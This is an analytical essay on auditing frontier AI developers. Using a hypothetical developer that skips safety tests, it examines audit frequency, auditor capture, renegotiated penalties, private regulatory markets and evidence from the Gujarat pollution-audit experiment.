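The regulator could also announce that this year's audit would fall on one of the five developers with the most dangerous models. Each of those five would then face a 0.2 probability of being audited, just high enough that complying would be no more expensive than falling short. The other five would have no reason to comply. That is a poor outcome, but better than choosing among all ten, which would deter nobody.

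Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a regulator could in principle audit all of them every year, which a tax authority with millions of taxpayers cannot do. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, ten audits of the lightest kind would cost $3 million to $6 million. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an official estimate of $7.5 million to $15 million a year for a board that California considered creating to set standards for children's chatbots. Light audits of every leading developer would be affordable by that standard.

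Because the lightest audit cannot check a company's documents against its practice, its chance q of catching Calder's skipped tests may be close to zero. Whether a deeper audit is worthwhile depends on the ratio of its cost k to q. Raising q from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces shortfalls only if the cost of an audit rises by less than half. If the cost instead doubles from 5 to 10, the share of companies that fall short rises from 17% to 22%, because the regulator becomes more reluctant to audit. The case for deep audits is stronger when lighter ones would miss the shortfall.

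Expertise may limit a regulator more than money does. The regulator has to recruit people who can read a training log, and with only ten companies to inspect, its staff will get little practice.

### What developers infer when no audit comes

Calder may not know how many audits its regulator can carry out. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models what a firm learns from waiting when it deals with an inspector over many periods. A constrained inspector can audit only rarely. A functioning inspector chooses between low and high effort, and at either level audits more often than a constrained one. Some firms always comply, and others, which Lukyanov calls strategic, violate the rule when they benefit from doing so. Both sides see whether an audit takes place, but the firm can't see the inspector's effort. An audit may miss a violation, but if it detects one, the relationship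 ends.

In Lukyanov's numerical example, a constrained inspector audits in 2% of periods, and a functioning one audits in 20% or 80%, depending on its effort. An audit detects a violation 90% of the time. A strategic firm that thought only about the current period would violate if the chance of an audit were below about 22%.

The firm initially thinks the inspector is equally likely to be functioning or constrained. If it assumes that a functioning inspector will make a high effort, it estimates a 41% chance of an audit, which is enough to deter it. If no audit comes, the firm becomes 83% sure that the inspector is constrained, because a functioning inspector making a high effort would fail to audit in only one period in five. Its estimate of the chance of an audit in the next period then falls to 15%, and after a second period without an audit it falls to 5%.

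Lukyanov defines a capacity trap as a situation in which strategic firms violate their obligations because they expect too few audits to deter them, even though a functioning inspector is working as hard as it can. The inspector is no weaker than before, but firms have come to expect less of it, and extra effort cannot change that until it produces an audit they can see.

Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed audits leads to this trap in every equilibrium of the model, as long as the firm's reputation for complying is not already too strong. If a firm values the next period's profits half as much as this period's, 61 missed audits are sufficient. At 90%, 575 are sufficient, and at 99%, 9,892. Lukyanov stresses that these are sufficient bounds rather than predictions. They are high partly because the proof allows for a functioning inspector that has been making little effort, which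 makes a missed audit weaker evidence that the inspector is not functioning. If firms assumed that a functioning inspector always made a high effort, two missed audits would be enough at 90%. The theorem therefore shows that the trap can happen but gives almost no guidance on how soon.

A regulator can recover its reputation by completing an audit, even one that finds nothing. In the example, a functioning inspector at high effort is forty times as likely as a constrained one to carry out an audit in any period, so one clean audit outweighs two missed ones. A constrained inspector may also complete an audit by chance and gain the same reputation, but it will probably lose that reputation before its next audit, which comes fifty periods later on average.

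A clean audit also improves the firm's reputation. If strategic firms have been violating, one clean audit in the example raises from 5% to 34% the probability that this firm is the kind that always complies. The inspector then has less reason to keep inspecting. Lukyanov's results do not settle what happens once the firm's reputation has risen far enough.

He also compares two enforcement systems with the same average audit rate of 11.2%. In one, constrained inspectors audit 10% of the time and functioning ones 70%. In the other, the rates are about 10.6% and 40%. Because the second system's rates are closer together, its firms lose less confidence when no audit comes. In this example, the second system also reduces the expected loss to society over two periods, but only from 12.96 to 12.94. This is a reason to prefer a modest audit programme that runs reliably over an ambitious one that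 often stalls, though the example gives no reason to expect a large benefit.

In the model, a detected violation ends the relationship, so it fits a regulator that can take away a licence better than one that only imposes fines. It still suggests that Calder's regulator should announce every audit it completes, including those that find no breach. If it published only breaches, other developers could not tell whether a year without announcements meant clean audits or no audits.

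### When developers shape the evidence

The inspection game treats q as a fixed feature of the audit. In practice Calder writes the logs that the inspectors will read, so it has some control over q. Burnat and Davidson build this into their model by letting the vendor choose how easy its system is to audit. Customers insist on a minimum, and the vendor meets it exactly, because any further openness would cost money and increase the chance of a penalty. Burnat and Davidson call it proxy compliance when a vendor meets the visible minimum but skimps on reducing harm.

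Burnat and Davidson prove that enough independent auditing ends proxy compliance, even when customers are completely locked in. In their worked example, the visible minimum is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which by itself produces usable evidence 18% of the time. For the vendor to make the socially best effort, independent audits would have to add 0.42 to its exposure to enforcement. Without those audits, customers would have to raise the visible minimum to about 0.92 to get the same result. Doubling the penalty would cut the independent auditing required to about 0.12. A larger penalty works here, unlike in the inspection game, because the amount of independent auditing is fixed and does not fall when penalties rise. Burnat and Davidson add that a captured or merely ceremonial audit contributes little.

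Calder would not benefit from poor records if a test without a log counted as a test it did not run. This rule would raise q but also f, since some compliant companies lose files. If q rose from 0.6 to 0.9 and f from 0.1 to 0.3, the gap would widen from 0.5 to 0.6, giving developers slightly more reason to comply. Companies could then lower f by keeping better records.

Even complete records may not reveal a company that obeys the letter of a rule as cheaply as possible. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates 80 firms that learn by trial and error and copy profitable rivals. They choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. The paper tests five kinds of regulation, each in thirty runs of 240 periods. Some of the rules are vague, and others are precise enough for a computer to check. The table gives averages for the last 30%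 of each run.

| Regulation | Share of firms just inside the legal limit | Share breaking the rule | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, never updated | 0.367 | 0.223 | 0.175 |
| Precise rule, never updated | 0.411 | 0.271 | 0.202 |
| Precise rule, updated when harm or crowding near the limit rises | 0.409 | 0.224 | 0.194 |
| Precise rule, regulator that learns by trial and error | 0.382 | 0.185 | 0.183 |
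| Precise rule, anti-gaming design | 0.380 | 0.211 | 0.177 |

The anti-gaming design adds some randomness to audits, without increasing their average number, and an outcome guardrail that triggers an intervention when a noisy and partly delayed measure of harm is high. A smaller set of runs tested the parts separately. With the full design and an audit probability of 0.12, harm was 0.177. Without the design's special features, but with an audit probability of 0.16, harm was 0.196. Removing only the guardrail gave 0.197, and removing only the randomness gave 0.179. Increasing audits by a third therefore reduced harm much less than adding the guardrail did.

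All the data are synthetic, and some of the results follow from how He built the simulation. The vague rule has the lowest harm in the table, but He assumes that precise rules help firms copy one another and make loopholes more harmful. When He improved only the precision of the regulator's measurements, harm was 0.179, compared with 0.201 when all the effects of precise rules applied. The simulation is therefore weak evidence for vague rules.

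The guardrail would also be harder to use on AI developers. It works when harmful conduct shows up in a measure of harm, but the accidents that Calder's tests are meant to prevent are rare. A regulator could watch for near misses or poor results in independent tests, but it would sometimes act against developers that had obeyed the rule. In the simulation, the intervention rate rose from 0.041 under the fixed precise rule to 0.098 under the anti-gaming design. Calder recommends that a guardrail normally trigger a review rather than automatic liability, and that firms receive reasons and a chance to contest it.

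### Making sure that audits happen

*Random selection* is useful mainly because it lets inspectors do more with a small budget. Calder skipped fifteen of its forty tests. If inspectors asked for the records of five tests chosen at random, they would have a 92% chance of picking at least one that Calder never ran. If Calder had skipped only two, the chance would be 24%. Sampling can therefore reduce k considerably with little loss of q, at least when the shortfall is large and the records are genuine.

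A lottery alone does not give the regulator a reason to hold the draw or to audit the developers drawn. In *Mediated audits*, Pollrich (2017) studies a more elaborate use of chance for a principal who cannot commit to an audit frequency. The agent reports to a mediator, who selects a contract at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so the mediator controls how much the principal knows when deciding whether to audit. This can work better than offering the agent a menu of contracts. Such a scheme would be difficult to write into a safety law, but an independent body could at least draw the developers' names and publish them.

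A *statutory duty to audit* addresses the missing promise more directly. If the law requires at least three audits a year for the ten developers, the regulator cannot save money by skipping them. It could still cut spending by doing them badly, because a court can count audits more easily than it can judge their thoroughness. If q dropped to 0.3, three audits a year would produce an expected extra penalty of only 6, and developers would skip the work. The law would therefore have to specify what an audit includes, such as access to original logs and interviews with engineers, and the legislature would have to pay for it.

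Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, offer another solution, using income tax as the example. A government can delegate audit policy to a manager and reward the manager according to totals that everyone can observe. This works as well as if the government could commit to a full audit policy. A government that keeps control of audits does worse, even if it commits to the same totals. If an AI regulator's budget depended on how many audits it completed, its head would carry them out even when expecting to find nothing, though this reward would also favour quantity over depth.

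Fees can remove the regulator's financial reason to skip audits. In the running example, two audits a year cost 10, or 1 for each of the ten developers. If the developers pay this in advance and the law allows the agency to spend it only on audits, the agency saves nothing by skipping one. The agency should collect the fee from all developers and choose the auditors itself. *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) finds that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless even when the penalties for fraud are very high.

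Letting the agency keep the fines would be riskier. An audit of a fully compliant developer would bring in an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 from false findings, twice what the audit costs. The agency would audit everyone and developers would comply, but each would lose an average of 10 a year to wrongful fines, as much as the safety work costs. The agency would also have little reason to correct its mistakes.

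*Automated compliance* could change costs for both developers and regulators. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply, including testing other models, watching for incidents and writing reports for regulators. This would mostly reduce c, the amount a developer saves by skipping the work. If c fell from 10 to 5, one audit a year would be just enough to deter ten developers. But if the regulator could choose how often to audit, one developer in six would still fall short. Reducing that share requires cheaper or better audits. If automation cut k from 5 to 1, for example by checking every log instead of a sample, the share would fall to one in thirty.

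O'Keefe and Frazier accept that automation cannot shorten a waiting period whose length is set by law, and that some tests need human participants. They suggest that a law could take effect only once suitable tools exist. In their illustration, an official must first determine that a tool exists that can decide whether the law covers a given model, with error rates of no more than 1% and a price of no more than $10,000 per evaluation. They acknowledge that dangerous abilities might arrive before the tool does. Developers could also lobby over the official's decision, and delaying it would have the same effect as a waiver.

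O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that regulators might inspect companies less often if those companies use approved compliance tools properly. A company could abuse this by giving the tool incomplete information or manipulating it into reporting compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny such a company any special treatment, but the regulator would first have to discover the abuse. It would therefore need to keep inspecting some users of the tools at random and compare the information they gave the tools with their original records.

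## What happens when the auditor depends on the developer

A regulator that has too little reason to audit can pay someone else to do it. *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (Strausz, 1997) compares the two arrangements in a model where either the principal or a hired supervisor can check the agent's hidden effort. Both would use the same methods, and neither can commit in advance to checking. The principal still gains from hiring the supervisor, because delegation lets it regulate incentives more precisely and commit to a wider range of wages.

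The inspection game suggests why. Calder's regulator gains 50 from catching a shortfall and pays 5 for each audit, so auditing stops being worthwhile once fewer than one developer in six falls short. The regulator cannot easily change its own gain from a case, but it can contract to pay an outside auditor 100 for every real shortfall the auditor proves. If the auditor bears the cost of 5, auditing remains worthwhile until the share of developers that fall short drops to about 8%. A contract could instead pay a fixed fee for each completed audit, which would give the auditor a reason to audit even when every developer complies.

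However, Calder can now try to influence the auditor by offering money, promising more work, or hiring a different auditor next year. In the working-paper version of his article, Strausz finds that delegation is still worthwhile when the supervisor and the agent can collude, but that collusion limits the rewards the principal can use.

### The price of an honest report

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985; journal version 1986) set out the standard model of this problem. A principal employs an agent to produce something and a supervisor to gather information about the agent. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence of how favourable the agent's working conditions are. It can hide evidence but cannot forge it, and it can make a private deal with the agent. Tirole's main point is that such deals may greatly reduce both the supervisor's effort and the flow of information to the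 principal.

The basic lesson follows from what each side stands to lose. Suppose the auditor has proof that Calder skipped fifteen tests. Calder has already saved the 10 that the work would have cost, so it now compares the price of the auditor's silence with the fine it expects to pay. It will offer up to (1 − ρ)F. A secret payment is probably worth less to the auditor than it costs Calder, because they have to disguise it and risk prosecution. Let t be the value to the auditor of each unit that Calder spends. The auditor will report the shortfall if its reward R for doing so satisfies

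R ≥ t(1 − ρ)F

With a fine of 100 and no chance of a waiver, the auditor's reward must be at least 100 if secret payments lose none of their value, or 30 if they lose 70% of it. Doubling the fine doubles the reward needed. Unless the reward rises too, κ may rise with F, which is another reason a larger fine may work less well than expected.

The government could pay the reward out of the fine, but an auditor who earns money from adverse findings may start to invent them. Tirole's assumption that the supervisor cannot forge evidence rules this out. That is reasonable for a missing test log, but less so for a judgement about whether Calder's engineers repaired a fault properly. An auditor could even demand payment from a compliant developer in return for not reporting a false finding.

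Calder might also pay the auditor not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model. They distinguish a deal in which the supervisor misreports what it found from one in which it stops monitoring before finding anything. They show that the principal can ignore the second kind if monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost. In the audit condition, a deal not to look reduces q and leaves no suppressed finding for anyone to discover later. The contract should therefore specify which records the auditor must open as well as what it must report.

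Commercial pressure may be more common than bribery. Suppose the auditor makes a profit of 2 a year from Calder's contract and values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's. The contract's future profits are then worth 18. If Calder would replace an auditor who reported a shortfall, an honest report costs the auditor 18, although nobody has offered a bribe or broken a law. The regulator could compensate the auditor, but it would be simpler for the regulator to choose the auditor instead of Calder. Field researchers have measured the effects of this change in other industries.

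### Checking the auditor's work

Another remedy is to add a second auditor. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) studies a company whose owners can use an internal auditor, who may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who is expensive but assumed to be honest. The external auditor doesn't have to be sent every time, because a random chance of a second audit can deter collusion if the owners can punish those involved when it exposes a false report.

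Suppose the regulator sends a second auditor to re-examine one in five clean reports. The first auditor found the missing tests in Calder's logs, so a second auditor with the same logs will probably find them too, say 90% of the time. A suppressed finding then has an 18% chance of being discovered. The penalty for suppression must be at least 100 to offset the 18 that the first auditor would lose by angering Calder.

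Outright bribery is harder to deter. Calder would still face an 18% risk of the fine after bribing the first auditor, so it would pay up to 82 for a clean report. If the auditor valued the bribe in full, the penalty for suppression would have to exceed 450, which may be more than a small auditing firm owns.

All this depends on the second auditor being honest, so it should not sell other services to developers or hope to become Calder's regular auditor. The regulator also needs a reason to order second audits, since these audits will rarely find anything if the first auditors are honest. A legal minimum number of second audits would help, as it would for first audits.

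### Capture and renegotiation together

In the running example, the expected extra penalty is 25 when nobody suppresses a finding or cancels a fine. If auditors suppress 40% of adverse findings, so that κ = 0.4, the expected extra penalty falls to 15. It also falls to 15 if auditors are honest but renegotiation removes 40% of penalties. Calder complies in either case, because skipping the work would save it only 10. If both happen, the expected penalty falls to 25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 9, and Calder skips the work.

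A developer pays a penalty only if the auditor reports the shortfall and the government then enforces the penalty, so the probabilities of these two steps multiply. Suppose honest auditors would have reported 100 real shortfalls. If captured auditors report only 60 of them and the government cancels 40% of the resulting penalties, developers pay only 36. The table shows the highest chance of renegotiation at which Calder still complies.

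| Chance that the auditor suppresses an adverse finding (κ) | Highest ρ at which Calder complies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0 |

A government that knows it will sometimes give way therefore needs more independent auditors than a firm government does.

The arithmetic holds only if capture and renegotiation are unrelated, but the same developers may be good at both. Suppose four developers in ten can always silence their auditors and obtain waivers, and the other six can do neither. Of every 100 penalties, 60 now survive instead of 36. But the six weaker developers face the full penalty of 25 and comply, while the four powerful ones face no penalty and skip the work. If the powerful developers also have the most capable models, a good average compliance rate would be misleading.

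A softened report also makes it easier for a minister to grant a waiver, because an honest finding on the public record would make the waiver embarrassing. Frequent waivers, in turn, give an auditor less reason to risk losing a client over a finding that the government will probably ignore. But they also reduce the most Calder would pay for silence, from 100 to 60 when ρ = 0.4. Which effect on the auditor is larger probably depends on whether it is worried about its reputation and future contracts or tempted by a bribe.

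### Paying auditors to be vigilant

An auditor may also neglect its work without any deal with the developer, because good audits cost more than bad ones. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model a market of fifty private auditors, which they call regulators, and fifty AI companies. The government cannot directly tell good auditors from bad ones. A high-quality auditor detects unsafe conduct 60% of the time. A low-quality auditor never detects it, but earns 1 unit more for each company it oversees.

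In the model, AI companies compete to be first with a new technology. They can always work safely, always cut corners, or work safely only when they face a high-quality auditor. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before they decide. In the main version, an auditor that catches an unsafe company slows its development to half the normal safe speed. Over time, auditors and companies tend to copy their most successful peers.

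Bova and colleagues compare three ways for the government to pay auditors. It can give every auditor a flat payment, or give a bounty only to an auditor who catches an unsafe company. Under "vigilant" incentives, it pays every auditor but takes the payment back from any who failed to detect unsafe conduct. The table shows the auditor's profit when the payment is 1.2 and companies work safely only under a high-quality auditor.

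| Payment | High-quality auditor | Low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |

The flat payment does not change the advantage of being a low-quality auditor. The bounty fails because a high-quality auditor deters companies from working unsafely, which leaves it nobody to catch, while a low-quality auditor can't catch the many unsafe companies it faces. Vigilant payments reward the high-quality auditor for deterrence, and here they make high quality more profitable whenever the payment exceeds the profit difference of 1.

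The effects depend on the risk of disaster and on how much faster a company can work by cutting corners. Bova and colleagues focus on a "dilemma zone", where companies would do better if they all worked safely but competition pushes them to cut corners. In one of their examples, cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60% risk of disaster. Without effective auditing, two competing companies would earn about 49 each on average if both worked safely and about 30 if both cut corners. Bounties have almost no effect in this zone because auditors do not invest, so companies keep cutting corners. With vigilant payments, many auditors invest and unsafe conduct falls, though some auditors later grow complacent and some companies return to cutting corners.

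At higher levels of risk, companies work safely even without auditors. When the risk is low and the gain in speed is large, auditors can slow down companies that society would prefer to let take risks, which Bova and colleagues call over-regulation. Larger payments and higher detection rates can make over-regulation worse, and Bova and colleagues find that a detection rate of about 60% works best in their main example. A government regulator with the same detection rate would eliminate unsafe conduct throughout the dilemma zone, but it would cause much more over-regulation elsewhere because it would keep auditing when private auditors had stopped investing.

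This warning depends on how the model measures social welfare. In the basic version, welfare is the total payoff to AI companies, and a disaster harms only the company that caused it. Accepting a 50% chance of disaster to work four times as fast then looks worthwhile. Bova and colleagues use similar figures to illustrate how auditing language models might mainly cause over-regulation. When they add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the technology's benefits to society, auditing improves welfare much more, and once such harm is large enough, over-regulation is no longer an important concern. The version with outside harm is more relevant to Calder's law because the law's tests concern cyberattacks and biological weapons, which mostly harm outsiders.

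*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), the published version of the study, reports several further checks. Auditing is less effective with ten AI companies instead of fifty, which is a bad sign for an industry with few leading developers. Reducing the number of auditors to ten makes no difference. The benefits of vigilant payments weaken if bounties make up 10% of the money and disappear at 20%. A large enough penalty for negligent auditors removes low-quality auditing except at the lowest risks.

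The vigilant scheme requires the government to find out when an auditor has missed something, which is demanding. In the model, the government always finds out. If it instead finds out with probability d, a low-quality auditor keeps its payment of 1.2 with probability 1 − d, and high-quality auditing is more profitable only if d is above 0.83. Raising the payment to 2 lowers the threshold to 0.5. But if a regulator could discover most missed shortfalls by itself, it would have less need for private auditors. The scheme is more practical if the regulator checks a random sample, as with second audits, and adds a substantial penalty to the lost payment.

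Bova and colleagues do not model auditor capture, and Bova acknowledges that the rewards a developer offers an auditor for approving its system might outweigh anything the government offers. The government's payment would then have to cover both the cost of a good audit and what the auditor would gain by pleasing the developer.

### Private regulators that compete for developers

Some proposals would make private bodies responsible for more than checking records. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, because AI companies hold most of that knowledge. But if governments leave the details to industry, private companies decide how much risk the public should bear. Her solution, developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a regulatory market.

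The government would set the outcomes that developers must achieve. For example, an AI model must not make it easier for a non-state group to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. The government would then license several private regulators to turn those outcomes into technical requirements and check that developers meet them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators and stay in good standing with it. Hadfield expects competition to lower the cost of compliance and attract investment in better ways to test and monitor AI.

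Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private regulators would audit participating developers once a year. In return, a developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it broke its regulator's standards or behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Ball argues that AI is a foundational technology like electricity or the telephone network, whose providers are generally not liable for their customers' misuse. He also thinks that competing private regulators would adapt faster than a single government agency and could specialise, for example in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

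In Ball's scheme, a developer that loses the legal protection returns to the ordinary law, so the penalty F is the value of that protection. If the protection is worth 40 to Calder, a yearly audit with the same gap of 0.5 between q and f gives an expected extra penalty of 0.5 × 40 = 20, which is enough to make Calder comply. If κ and ρ are both 0.4, the expected extra penalty falls to 7.2 and Calder skips the work. The scheme also has no effect on a developer that thinks the protection is worth less than the cost of joining.

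The obvious objection to both schemes is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Bova and colleagues expect that companies would pay more to private regulators who seem likely to judge them favourably. Hadfield accepts that private regulators will want to attract customers, and thinks this usefully pushes them to avoid imposing needless burdens. But she argues that this pressure is limited because a regulator that fails to achieve the government's outcomes, commits fraud or takes bribes can lose its licence, and with it all its customers.

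This reply is stronger when the regulator has more customers. Suppose each customer is worth 18 to it in future profit. Reporting Calder's shortfall loses one customer, while suppressing it loses all of them if the government finds out and withdraws the licence. A private regulator with five customers will therefore report the shortfall if the chance of discovery is at least one in five. With two customers, the chance must be at least one in two. If strictness also drives away other customers, the chance must be higher still. Ten developers cannot support many private regulators with five customers each, so a market with more competing regulators may also have more that depend heavily on each customer.

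Ball's answer to a "race to the bottom" also puts pressure on developers. If a private regulator loses its licence for negligence, every developer it certifies loses its legal protection, so a careful developer has a reason to avoid a lax regulator in case another customer causes a serious accident. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. But a government may hesitate to remove the protection of several leading developers over one developer's misconduct, just as Calder's regulator hesitated to ban a valuable model. If developers expect it to hesitate, the threat will deter them less. Hadfield argues that licensing several regulators makes the threat credible, presumably because customers can move to another one. The threat would be weaker if one private regulator oversaw most of the industry.

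Hadfield wants developers to be able to transfer their data to a new regulator, both to encourage competition and to make it practical to close a bad regulator. That would also let Calder leave a strict regulator quickly. The government could require Calder to explain any change of regulator and order a second audit when a developer switches soon after an adverse finding.

A harder problem for Hadfield's scheme is how to measure outcomes. She argues that a government can judge whether private regulators achieve the required results even if it doesn't know the best method. This works for frequent events such as car accidents but works poorly for rare catastrophes. For those, the government would have to inspect the regulators' tests and methods, which requires some of the expertise the scheme was meant to make unnecessary. Hadfield acknowledges that the system's integrity depends entirely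 on the government's ability to oversee private regulators. She expects this to be easier than overseeing developers directly, because there would be fewer regulators than developers, the government could demand whatever data it needed, and rival regulators would have a reason to expose one another's false claims.

Hadfield also compares private regulators with real public ones. Politicians need campaign money, officials move between government and industry, and public agencies often have too little expertise and too much information to process. She concludes that capture is probably no more likely with private regulators than with public ones, and may be less likely. Her conclusion is a reasonable caution against assuming that a public auditor has κ = 0, but it is a judgement about incentives, and she does not measure either risk.

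### A regulator that the industry funds

The industry could fund a single regulator instead of creating competing ones. A writer posting as Mark on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes a self-regulatory organisation, a body that companies run together under a government agency's supervision. The American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for its member firms, which trade securities for customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve those rules.

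Mark argues that an AI company that spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. A shared organisation could impose the same requirements on everyone, including tests by outside experts before release. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. Because industry would fund it, the organisation could pay market wages without the limits on government salaries. AI companies would also lend it safety staff to help write the audit rules.

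If all developers had to belong to a single organisation, Calder could not shop around for a more lenient regulator or threaten to leave. But Calder's competitors on the board may also want weak audits, particularly if they have skipped tests themselves. The staff who write the audit rules may also expect to return to jobs at the companies those rules cover. Mark replies that every system faces capture, including the present one, and that a formal public process would be better than today's opaque lobbying. This is a stronger argument for publishing the organisation's decisions than for giving companies seats on its board. The supervising agency could also appoint the auditors and protect their budget from the board.

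Hadfield objects to FINRA's monopoly because she thinks competition would produce better regulatory technology. She notes that some critics think FINRA has become too much like a government agency. If the aim is only to keep κ low, this resemblance may be an advantage.

### Capturing the rule instead of the audit

Industry can also weaken an obligation without influencing any audits. Suppose Calder and its rivals persuade the legislature to require twenty-five tests instead of forty before development begins. An honest auditor would then find no missing tests. The audit condition would not reveal the problem either. It would be easier to satisfy, because a shorter list reduces c.

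Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, addresses the wider danger that companies will use new AI safety regulation to serve their own interests at the public's expense. Their influence does not always weaken a rule, since a large developer might support expensive requirements that it can afford and a small rival cannot. Companies can also gain this influence without corruption. Bova points out that people qualified to regulate an industry often come from it and may share its assumptions about which risks matter.

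Independent auditors cannot correct a bad rule, although their reports may provide evidence that it is too weak. Open consultation, public records of lobbying, and technical advisers with no financial interest in the outcome are more direct remedies. Ball suggests similar protections for the staff of private regulators: requirements to sell investments in AI companies, a ban on board members with recent industry jobs, and a limit on the share of staff from the industry.

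Private regulators and self-regulatory organisations make it harder to separate the two kinds of capture, because the same body writes the technical requirements and checks whether developers meet them. A private regulator that wants to please Calder can decide in advance that twenty-five tests are enough and then truthfully report that Calder passed, without having to suppress a finding and risk exposure. A second auditor who checked Calder against the same list of tests would agree. To catch this, the government would have to compare different regulators' lists, for instance by asking one private regulator to test a model that another had approved and explain any difference in their conclusions.

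## What field studies of audits in other industries found

Researchers have tested several remedies for audit capture on working auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the most relevant experiment, which covered 473 factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. For a random half of the factories, the researchers worked with the state pollution regulator to change who chose the auditor, who paid the auditor, and who checked the results.

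### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing pollution limits. Each factory with high pollution potential hires a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons. The auditor measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases and reports to the factory and the regulator. The scheme had several safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No audit firm could serve a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

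Under the usual system, the factory chose the auditor and paid for the report. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Factories under this system that disclosed a payment had paid 24,000 rupees on average. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were probably charging too little to take all the samples the law required.

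The researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements at the same places, a procedure they call a backcheck. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors also put 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the backchecks. If factories had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the backcheck readings would have clustered in that range too.

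In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

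Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The table compares auditors' reports with backchecks late in the second year. Its last row is calculated from the study's estimates, assuming that auditors never falsely reported a violation.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
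| Readings above the limit, according to backchecks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of real violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

The last row corresponds to q(1 − κ) in the audit condition, the chance that an audit both finds a real shortfall and reports it. The experiment can't separate q from κ, because an auditor who never took a sample had no finding to suppress. Missed shortfalls and suppressed findings had the same source in Gujarat, since a factory that buys a clean report doesn't need the auditor to measure anything.

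A change of this size would lead Calder to comply at much higher chances of renegotiation, ρ. Suppose that its auditors report real shortfalls at these rates and make no false findings, and keep the earlier audit probability of 0.5, fine of 100 and saving of 10. Calder would then comply at any ρ up to 0.43 with auditors like those in the usual system, and up to 0.77 with auditors like those in the reformed system.

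The reform changed how existing auditors reported, rather than finding more honest ones. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at factories in the reformed system. Duflo and colleagues also compared these firms' reports with the backchecks and found a difference in the same direction, but it is less certain because far fewer readings have a matching backcheck. An AI regulator might therefore get better reports from existing auditors by changing the terms on which they work.

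### Which part of the reform mattered

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. The timing of accuracy pay provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at factories in the reformed system fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) at the start of the second, when accuracy pay began. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed that winter may explain the jump, but factories in the usual system had no such jump.

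The evidence on backchecks is more tentative. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also backchecked some factories in the usual system, which their auditors had not expected. Audit firms that had recently been backchecked at one of these factories then reported more accurately at others. This fits the earlier argument for second audits, that auditors are honest partly because someone else may check the same records.

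Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If the factory still chooses its auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some backchecks. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the samples. Without backchecks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or return part of it to the factory. The old safeguards had this last weakness, since the rules threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their certificates but nobody routinely repeated their measurements.

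American company audits combine regulatory oversight with auditors whom the companies choose and pay. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the PCAOB inspects auditing firms, decides who may audit public companies, and sets fines. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the law did not require this. The Gujarat experiment did not test oversight combined with company-paid auditors, so it cannot show how well such oversight works on its own. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire its auditor directly.

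Two studies of credit rating agencies suggest that the prospect of future business affects judgement even in a sophisticated industry. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied a single agency and found that its internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team with closer ties to the business side.

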